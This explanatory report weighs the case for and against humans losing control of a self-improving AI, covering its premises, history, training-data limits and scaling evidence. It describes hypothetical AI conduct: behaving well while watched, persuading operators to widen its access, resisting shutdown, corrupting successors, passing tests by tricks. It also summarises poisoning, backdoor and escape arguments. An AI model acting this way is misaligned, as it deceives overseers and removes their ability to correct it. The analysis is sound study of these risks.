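# Loss of human control over a self-improving AI trained on the world's data: the case for and against

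## The scenario and the argument behind it

The loss-of-control scenario is a forecast in which a company trains an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system on most of what humanity has recorded, the system becomes able to build better versions of itself, people lose the power to direct or stop it, and economies and institutions suffer severe and lasting damage. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, science-fiction writers and a small number of computer scientists. It drew much wider attention in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three rival American AI companies, called for slower development. They warned that AI could soon improve on its own and escape human control, according to the TimesLIVE article *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026).

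In a typical version of the scenario, a laboratory has an AI system that can write programs and run experiments about as well as its staff, and it sets thousands of copies to work on the next system. The next system is better at the work, so the one after it comes sooner. After several rounds, the human researchers no longer understand the newest system, which has picked up an aim that nobody intended. The system isn't hostile to people, but whatever its aim is, more computers and money will help it succeed, and being switched off will stop it. So it behaves well while people are watching and persuades them to give it wider access to networks and infrastructure. By the time its operators see the problem, they can no longer stop the system.

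Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September over safety concerns, acknowledged that this "sounds a little bit like science fiction" but called it "frighteningly real." Critics cited in *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) see the same developments as the automation of programming and don't think doom follows from it.

### The five premises

Written out as an argument, the scenario has five premises:

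1. Training on most recorded human data makes an AI broadly capable.
2. Such an AI can do AI research, so it improves itself or its successors quickly.
3. Its aims differ from ours, and it resists correction.
4. Its abilities give it power that people cannot check.
5. The result is severe, lasting harm to economies and institutions.

The fifth item is the argument's conclusion, but it belongs in the list because it needs its own evidence. A powerful system with strange aims might still leave banks, courts and elections more or less working.

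Premise 2 describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. People use the phrase for very different things. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies it to everything from a laboratory where humans still do almost all the work to one where they do none. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for the "full" form, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human contribution. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a modest kind has gone on for years, since programmers already use each generation of models to help write the code for the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). On the broad definition, premise 2 is partly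 true today, but that alone proves little about danger. The dramatic version of the scenario requires an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

Premise 3 requires the system both to be misaligned and to resist correction, and the first can happen without the second. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and most misalignment is harmless. A spam filter that blocks the wrong emails is misaligned in a loose sense, but its owner can adjust it. The usual reason for expecting resistance is that some goals, called instrumental goals, are useful for achieving almost any other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a machine whose only instruction is to make paperclips. It eventually turns all matter, including people, into paperclips, and it would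 resist being switched off because it could then make no more.

Some sceptics suspect that premise 4 makes the argument circular. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, set out both sides in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an interview with the Harvard Gazette. He said a superintelligence could by definition outfox us, much as he outfoxes his dog, which wants him to stay home in the morning and has never worked out how to keep him there. But when a danger follows "by definition", the premises may already contain the conclusion, and it remains an open question whether computers could reach kinds of intelligence that people could not fathom.

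The argument needs all five premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. For illustration, someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.328). This helps the sceptic against this route to harm, but there are other routes that do not need all five premises.

Humans could lose control of AI even without rapid self-improvement. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no explosion, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and many of the same dangers. In an even slower version, called gradual disempowerment, people as a whole lose influence as economies, states and culture come to depend less on human participation. This could happen without any system escaping, even if each one does roughly what its owner asks.

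AI can also cause harmful disruption without taking over. In one future Anthropic describes, progress stalls and AI stays at about its present level, but the company still expects major changes as businesses adopt existing systems. In another, humans still choose the research directions while AI does most of the rest, and a firm of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. A government could use the same efficiency to watch its whole population, or a propaganda office could use it to tailor its message to each reader. In those cases people give the orders, and the harm doesn't require an AI to have misaligned aims or escape control.

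Speed gets so much attention largely because it makes premises 3 and 4 easier to believe. Ord gives several reasons. Fast self-improvement would probably speed up AI's abilities more than it sped up safety research or public deliberation. Bigger jumps between one model and the next would remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A single misaligned AI could also deliberately corrupt all of its successors. Anthropic describes a less deliberate mechanism as well, in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as models build models, until it is common and nobody understands it. The company also considers the opposite possibility, that well-aligned systems will find safety methods people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't find any.

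### How developers make an AI system

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models or their descendants. A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output. Its behavior depends on its weights, typically many billions of numbers. These start out random, and training adjusts them.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect large amounts of text and other data and split the text into tokens, which are on average slightly shorter than an English word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually came next, its error on that token, called the loss, is −log p. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows as p falls. An algorithm then calculates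 which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well. To do so, it has had to learn a great deal of grammar and fact, and something that at least works like reasoning, none of which anyone entered by hand.

After pretraining, a model continues documents but does not yet answer questions reliably or carry out tasks. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come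 from these later stages, so "trained on the world's data" only partly describes where current abilities come from. Reinforcement learning also bears on premise 3, because it strengthens whatever earns the score, and a program that passes its tests by a trick scores as well as one that does the task properly.

A trained model's weights are a file that a company can copy to as many machines as it has chips for. Ordinary use does not change the weights. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model proposes a step, other software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the model proposes the next step. Training and running AI systems takes computing power, or compute, and a laboratory's supply of it limits how many experiments and agents it can run at once.

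In practice, "improving itself" is fairly mundane work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the steps: designing a possible improvement, writing tests of model performance, building the software to try the idea at scale, catching the bugs, and putting the ideas that succeed into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. An agent that did all of this would usually be building a new model with new weights, a child in Zittrain's analogy, instead of modifying itself. This counts against the scenario, because a misaligned system, like its own developers, would have no guarantee that the model it built would share its aims.

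Developers often say that they grow these systems more than they design them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that ordinary software does something because a human specifically programmed it to, whereas nobody knows in precise terms why a generative model chooses one word over another. He credits the comparison with growing to his co-founder Chris Olah, and likens the work to raising a plant or a bacterial colony, in which people set the conditions and the internal mechanisms emerge. A model's aims are therefore not written in any line of code that an engineer could correct. Researchers have to infer them from behaviour or from partial readings of the network's internal activity.

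This supports the worry about premise 3, but it also somewhat weakens the older illustrations. The paperclip machine follows one literal command to the end, whereas current models get their tendencies from an enormous amount of human writing and many thousands of scored tasks. They could learn ordinary human restraint along with everything else. Not knowing a system's aims is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the aims are bad.

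### From Turing to the laboratories' plans

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the possibility of machines taking control in a 1951 talk. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits, so at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian novel about a country that has banned machines for fear of them. In another talk that year, quoted in Wilks (2019), he considered keeping machines under human control by turning off the power "at strategic moments".

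The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

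People still quote the argument as Good (1965) put it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

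The argument is incomplete because a machine that could design better machines would not necessarily cause an "explosion". Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. People often leave out the proviso about docility when they quote the passage, though most of the present dispute is about that clause. It is an odd condition to rely on, because the machine itself has to tell us how to control it. OpenAI now expresses a similar hope when it argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

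Good favored building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. His guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" was a good one. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but no one did.

The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had not followed his argument to its disturbing conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control" some time between 2005 and 2030. He wrote that a machine of Good's kind would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He rejected the two obvious precautions, locking the machine in and building strict rules into it. Against the first, he asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly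 than they do. Over some years of their own time, the readers would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. Against the second, he argued that strict rules would make a machine less able, and that competition would favour machines without them. Both arguments assume a great deal about what intelligence can do. Vinge also allowed that the runaway might never happen, in which case hardware would level off because people could not automate the design work needed to keep it improving.

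The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into a research programme. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's explosion and argues that an AI could be dangerous without malice, because it could be indifferent to humans and compete with them for resources. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers. In the Oxford Martin School's summary (2014), the core of the argument is that just as the fate of many species now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves, our fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence. Humans have the first move, and Bostrom asked whether they could use that advantage to make an intelligence explosion survivable.

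By 2026 several companies had, for the first time, machines that could contribute much to AI research, and some aimed to automate more of it. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and called this the "core thrust" of its research programme (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the intern stage. The full researcher would be able to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the end point to Axios as a system that could be told "Make a better version of yourself" and would then do it (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He thought this more likely than not by the end of 2028.

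The companies' positions differ, and they are more guarded than the headlines suggest. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated researcher under human supervision. It says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue and admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Elon Musk of xAI has suggested that the process could be fully automated by 2027 at the latest. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued for carefully limited systems without high degrees of autonomy. The old objection that no serious engineer would try to build a self-improving AI no longer holds, though none of this shows that full self-improvement is possible.

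### Disruption, catastrophe and extinction

People who argue about "the danger" often mean different sizes of harm. Disruption means that economies or institutions work much worse for months or years, but people can still repair them. Examples are a long failure of payment systems or mass unemployment that a government handles badly. Catastrophe means death or collapse so widespread that recovery would take generations, if it happened at all. A permanent loss of control over AI would count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody, because repair would no longer be up to people. Extinction means that no people are left. Vinge listed it as one possible outcome but doubted that it was the most frightening.

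The distinction matters because a good objection to one grade may not apply to the others. If the size and spread of the human population would make it very hard for any machine to kill everyone, that is a reason to doubt extinction, but it has no bearing on whether a fault in trading software could wreck a pension system. If AI systems have no real aims, takeover becomes unlikely, but accidents and deliberate misuse do not. Zittrain reports that some experts consider language models essentially pattern-matchers, poorly suited to the conceptual leaps that real improvement requires. If they are right, premise 2 fails in its strong form, but a company could still rely on a language model that makes mistakes in its accounts.

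An AI agent that breaks into a website causes minor disruption, and several further premises are needed to conclude that AI could end civilisation. When the Harvard Gazette's interviewer noted the prevailing view that current models could not trigger a human catastrophe, Zittrain replied that the threshold for one is pretty high. His own concern is about failures below that threshold. Businesses and governments are using general-purpose AI to run supply chains, move and account for money, route aircraft and deploy armed forces, and he worries that small failures there could snowball in ways nobody has foreseen.

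Anthropic gives a reason to expect the larger changes to come slowly, even if AI research became fully automatic. More intelligence would not remove the need to wait decades to see a drug's long-term effects, or make it possible to hold an election before the constitution allows one. Markets and institutions would not have to change at once, and for most people the pace of life would still depend on the slowest steps. This argument makes a sudden transformation of the economy seem less likely. It is less reassuring about systems that already run at machine speed, such as payments and trading, because changes there do not have to wait for elections or clinical trials.

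## What training on the world's data means and what it gives an AI

Premise 1 of the argument is that training on most of what humanity has recorded makes an AI broadly capable. People often picture this as a system "absorbing global data", which can mean training on a stored snapshot of data, reading the live internet while doing a task, or continuing to learn as people use it.

### Snapshots, live reading and continuous learning

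Large language models are first trained on a snapshot of data. Developers copy web pages, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages, then add books, code and scientific papers and filter the result. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes a model's knowledge as bounded by this data. Because developers stop collecting on a cutoff date, the snapshot is always somewhat out of date. For Nemotron 3 Super, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, the pretraining data ends in June 2025 and the data for later training in February 2026, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Open-Source Speed Demon*.

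An agent with a browser can also read the live internet, and many agents do so in 2026. The model doesn't permanently learn what it reads, because ordinary use leaves its weights unchanged, but the agent can save notes to a file and read them next time. The model can also take in only a limited amount at once. For the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the limit is a million tokens, or about 800,000 words. That is a lot for one task, but far less than the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train the larger model.

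With continuous learning, ordinary use would change a model's weights, adding to its knowledge from day to day. As a general method, this is still mostly a research aim, and *DeepSeek-V4* lists "online learning" among future paradigms. Companies can already collect records of use and train a later version on them. This is slower, but people decide when the new version is ready and can test it before release. A model that learned continuously would change during use, with no release point at which people could test and approve each update, and last month's test results might no longer apply.

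### What the snapshot leaves out

A great deal of text is private. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold roughly a thousand trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. They doubted that developers would use much of this text, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and rival companies each control part of it. Medical files, company accounts and government records are also mostly missing from the public web.

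Other knowledge was never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse without being able to name the signs. A repair manual leaves out most of what a mechanic has learned by hand. Video captures some of this, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of online video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens of text. But a viewer can't learn how much force is too much by watching someone tighten a bolt.

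These gaps count against premise 1 more in some fields than in others. AI research leaves an unusually complete written record because the work consists largely of code, papers and measurements, while running a port or a hospital leaves a much thinner one. The gap in private records may also be narrower than it looks, because a company that gives an agent access to its files supplies data that the snapshot lacked, though only for the tasks it sets.

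### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text from the number and size of web pages. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, the average page at about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token at about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, the part that search engines can find, with a 95 per cent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

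They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and filtering experiments suggested that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without significantly hurting performance. But a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, which makes a dataset worth roughly three to five times its size. The final estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. That figure counts the repeats, so the amount of distinct usable text is several times smaller.

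Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. The researchers calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

To estimate demand, the study combined two projections. One extended the historical trend, in which the largest training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The other started from how much compute developers could afford. Together they gave an 80 per cent chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Developers who train small models on extra data to save on running costs would get there sooner.

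The group's record so far is mixed. In the first version of its forecast, in 2022, it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. That was wrong, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and papers, which raised the estimate of usable text about fivefold. Training on the same text more than once also turned out to work, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

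It is too early to tell whether the revised forecast is right, but disclosed training sets are growing more slowly than it assumed. In the spring of 2024, the largest held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At the assumed growth rate of 2.4 times a year, they would have reached 58 to 86 trillion by the spring of 2026. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal website that quotes developers' own reports, lists about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a month later, and 28.5 trillion for Zhipu AI's GLM-5 in February 2026. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports 15.5 trillion. DeepSeek used 32 and 33 trillion for its two V4 models. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) reports over 20 trillion for a small model released in August 2026.

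On these numbers, a large training run uses about a tenth of the 300 trillion tokens, and only about 1 per cent of all the text on the web, public and private, which Villalobos and colleagues put at 3,100 trillion tokens. So "most of what humanity has recorded" overstates the volume, at least for the models whose developers publish a figure. The phrase is closer to the truth for good public text. If 10 to 40 per cent of Common Crawl's roughly 130 trillion tokens is worth using, that is 13 to 52 trillion, and the largest disclosed training sets fall in the same range.

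All of these figures come from companies that let anyone download their models' weights. The most capable models are closed, and their developers often keep the size of the training set secret. Even open releases leave out a lot. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documents for 41 of them and found that 37 adequately reported the amount of data, but only three adequately reported the mix of subjects and only two the mix of languages. The documents for newer versions often disclosed less than those for older ones. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and the share of each, but its later reports have no equivalent list. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the world the training data covers.

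In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that after 2028 new internet text will not appear fast enough to sustain even today's pace of AI improvement.

### What more text would buy

Suppose that a developer could use all 300 trillion tokens. The standard way to estimate the benefit is a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla formula after a model they trained at DeepMind:

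L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because language is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a stranger will finish a sentence. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The team trained over 400 models and chose the five constants that best matched the results.

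With the published constants B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, the data penalty is about 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion. Using twenty times as much data therefore cuts the penalty by a little more than half, but the penalty was already small compared with the floor of 1.69.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the constants by reading 240 of the original data points off a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponents had added a further error. Their corrected constants (B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658) leave even less to gain:

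| | Published 2022 constants | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data penalty at 15 trillion tokens | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Data penalty at 300 trillion tokens | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Reduction in loss | 0.048 | 0.021 |

Both versions apply the formula far outside the range it was tested on. The original runs used at most 500 billion tokens, and 300 trillion is 600 times that. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit very long training runs. The general pattern, in which each doubling of data helps less than the one before, is much more reliable than the formula's exact predictions.

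More data may be worth having even though the loss falls by less than 3 per cent, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Almost any model can predict the word after "the United States of", but a few tokens depend on knowing an obscure fact or getting a step of reasoning right. If one token in a hundred is of this kind, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, the loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to about zero and the average loss falls by 0.046. A change of that size could therefore mean that the model has gone from nearly always failing at something to nearly always succeeding, or that it has improved slightly at everything. The formula gives only the average loss, so it can't be used to tell which has happened.

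DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an older model, Gopher, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and had about four times the data. The published formula gives a difference in loss of about 0.05 between them. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher got 60.0 per cent right and Chinchilla 67.6 per cent. That is a useful improvement, but it doesn't make Chinchilla a new kind of mind. If the formula is even roughly right, the remaining public text offers perhaps one more gain of this size, and further progress has to come from something other than more public text.

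### Synthetic data and model collapse

AI itself is one source of training text. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when models learn from text generated by other models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The output got steadily worse until it was repetitive nonsense. Rare information disappeared first. If a fact turns up once in every million sentences and a model generates a million sentences, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the fact won't appear at all, and later models then have no way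 to learn it. Each generation also adds its own mistakes to the ones it inherited.

The experiment is alarming if developers discard the old data each time, but they have little reason to. Even in the original study, keeping a tenth of the human text made the decline much milder. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which compares replacing the old data with new synthetic data to keeping all the data and adding to it. They calculated the error exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations when synthetic data replaces the old data. When data accumulates, the nth generation makes up 1/n of the total, and the extra error it contributes shrinks as 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value however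 many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

A limit on how much worse models get is a good reply to the claim that AI text will inevitably ruin future models. It is a weaker answer to the data shortage, because it doesn't show that AI text makes models better. Villalobos and colleagues described the evidence on synthetic data as mixed and noted that repeated training on it can bring diminishing or even negative returns.

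In practice, developers mostly use AI to rework human writing. The American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that Arcee's data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the collection those 17 trillion came from. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web pages. The supplier chose good documents and had a model turn them into questions and answers, rewrite them in the style of a teacher, or condense them. Rewriting keeps the content tied to something a person wrote, which is probably why it avoids collapse. It also means a headline token count overstates how much human text a model was trained on.

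Developers can also choose their text more carefully. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 project, DataComp for Language Models, that used a model to pick out the best web pages. A model with 7 billion weights, a tenth of Chinchilla's size, was trained on those pages and scored 64 per cent on the same exam subjects. The Epoch group had expected only modest gains from selection, so the stock of text may go further than the group's estimate implies.

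### Learning from answers that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, models can learn without any new human text. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer can be checked. The model makes many attempts, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. The marking adds information from outside the model. A wrong proof fails however plausible it sounds, so the model's mistakes don't build up as they do in model collapse.

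This method has precedents in games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game deciding who had won. AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems from synthetic examples alone. The common objection that a system trained on human writing can only imitate people therefore has some force for pretraining, but much less for a model that learns from a reliable check.

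Reliable checks are scarce in most areas of life. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research, where agents can try a change and quickly see whether it helped, with biology, where progress may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. A judge's ruling shows what one court decided, which may not have been right. Diplomatic strategies and company reorganisations are even harder to assess, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether the success in mathematics and code would carry over to ordinary language, where checking is difficult.

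Training should improve AI systems fastest at the AI research that premise 2 requires, because so much of that research is code with measurable results. Premise 4 depends partly on political judgement and on managing people over long periods, where feedback is poor. An AI could therefore be superhuman at designing its successor but fairly ordinary at running a country. Persuasion may be an exception, since an experimenter can measure within minutes whether someone has changed their mind.

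### How data shapes behaviour

Training data affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Later training can hide or reverse some of these effects, but not reliably all of them. Islam and Zaman cite research from 2026 in which models pretrained differently still behaved differently after identical later training.

Nobody can read all the data to check that it is harmless. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 200,000 years to get through 33 trillion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that a small number of planted documents could give a model a hidden behaviour. The number needed stayed about the same as the models and their training sets grew, so a larger dataset gave no protection. However, the behaviour in the main experiment was harmless, and the models were much smaller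 than today's best. It is uncertain whether the result would hold for complicated or dangerous behaviour, or whether the hidden behaviour would survive the later training that a commercial model goes through.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, had it generate unrelated material such as lists of numbers, and trained a second model on that material. The second model picked up the preference, even after the researchers had filtered out any visible reference to it. This worked when both models came from the same starting model but generally failed otherwise. The finding may weaken the earlier argument for safety that a misaligned system couldn't be sure its successor would share its aims. If the successor starts from the same base model and learns from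 the older system's output, some aims might carry over even if no one, including the older system, planned it. The argument still holds if the successor is trained from scratch with a different design.

Models also learn from what people write about AI, and the internet is full of stories in which machines turn on their makers and arguments like the one in this report's title. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several models from scratch with different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse on tests. Extra documents about AI behaving well made them behave much better, and part of the effect lasted through later training. The improvement is at least as important as the harm, because it gives developers an easy way to make models behave better. These results don't mean people should stop writing about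 the danger, since developers can filter or outweigh that writing far more easily than a society can do without it.

These experiments show that a model can acquire tendencies that nobody intended and nobody would notice by looking through the data. This supports the first half of premise 3, that an AI's aims may differ from ours, but gives little support to the second half, because an odd preference or a hidden behaviour is very different from a plan to resist correction.

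### Does breadth produce general ability?

There is good evidence that training on large amounts of varied data gives an AI broad abilities, up to a point. Chinchilla, which was trained on more data than Gopher, did better than Gopher on 51 of 57 exam subjects and worse on only four. Nobody had picked out the 51 subjects for special attention. Skills also transfer between kinds of data. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text and images together. Later training on text alone was enough to bring out its ability to reason about images, and worked better than adding visual examples that people had designed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that models' scores on different tests are well correlated, even across domains.

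A company with more compute and better engineers will probably do better at everything, which would also produce this correlation even if no skill helped with any other. Some of the evidence also points towards specialised training. The four subjects in which Chinchilla got worse were college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and a test of moral scenarios. Three of these require exact reasoning, for which training on more text seems to have been the wrong approach and checkable feedback later proved very useful. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The resulting model is general partly because people chose which skills to add.

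Premise 1 is largely true as a claim about breadth, but its usual wording overstates the role of the data. Pretraining on a wide range of text produces a model that knows something about nearly everything and can learn new tasks quickly. Later training produces the model's strongest abilities, particularly in areas where answers are easy to check. A sceptic can fairly say that pretraining has never been enough by itself, however much text was used, and the reply is that developers don't have to rely on it alone.

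### One dominant system or many similar ones

Public data makes the usual scenario, in which a single AI pulls ahead of all others, less likely because any developer with enough money can train on roughly the same text. So far, the followers have stayed fairly close. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its own model about three to six months behind the best systems in reasoning. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been seven months behind the American leaders on average since 2023, and in October 2026 it reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

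A dominant system would need an advantage that its rivals could not copy, such as far more compute, exclusive private data, or records of how millions of customers use it. Self-improvement could also provide that advantage. Ord argues that it would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A six-month lead is modest at today's pace, but if AI research went ten times faster for the leader alone, the leader would make five years of progress at the present rate in those six months. Data therefore makes many systems more likely than one, and a single winner becomes plausible mainly if premise 2 is true in its strong form.

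Having many AI systems is safer in one way, since no single one can easily overpower the rest. But systems that learn from the same web may share faults. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, well above chance. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If banks or hospitals buy from several suppliers hoping that one system will catch another's mistakes, they may get less protection than they expect. The same problem applies to a developer that uses one AI to supervise another.

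## How AI could improve itself, and what would limit the process

Premise 2 of the argument is that an AI able to do AI research would quickly improve itself or its successors. The process would speed up only if each improvement added more to the research effort than the next improvement required. Several researchers have tried to measure whether this condition would hold.

### From partial to full self-improvement

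Recursive self-improvement can be partial or full, depending on how much of the research people still do. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead classify systems by whether their method of improvement also gets better. Some programs, including certain computer viruses, rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. A weakly self-improving system gets better at its tasks by a fixed method, with shrinking gains. A strongly self-improving system also gets better at improving. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang place nearly all current systems at the weak level and find none in use that has convincingly gone beyond it.

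Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, a laboratory with no human staff could still make slower progress every year. By contrast, in the model in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress can accelerate even though people always keep some share of the research tasks, as long as that share shrinks fast enough.

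AI could improve AI through several loops. They differ greatly in generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes, which Ord puts at anything from seconds to decades:

| What AI improves | Time for one turn |
|---|---|
| Agent software: the instructions, tools and other programs around a model | As little as seconds |
| Post-training: the stages after pretraining | Usually much less than pretraining |
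| Pretraining | Months |
| Chip design | Years, because factories have to make the new chips |
| Chip manufacture | Up to decades for a new way of printing circuits |

The fastest loop, in which an agent keeps redesigning its own software around the same model, would probably improve the AI least. Ord expects such an agent to run out of improvements soon, and the evidence so far supports his view. Zhang and colleagues review methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, and find that the gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revision often makes the answers worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, relies on tests that people chose. The need for outside feedback is a weaker objection to the slower loops, because AI research has plenty of it.

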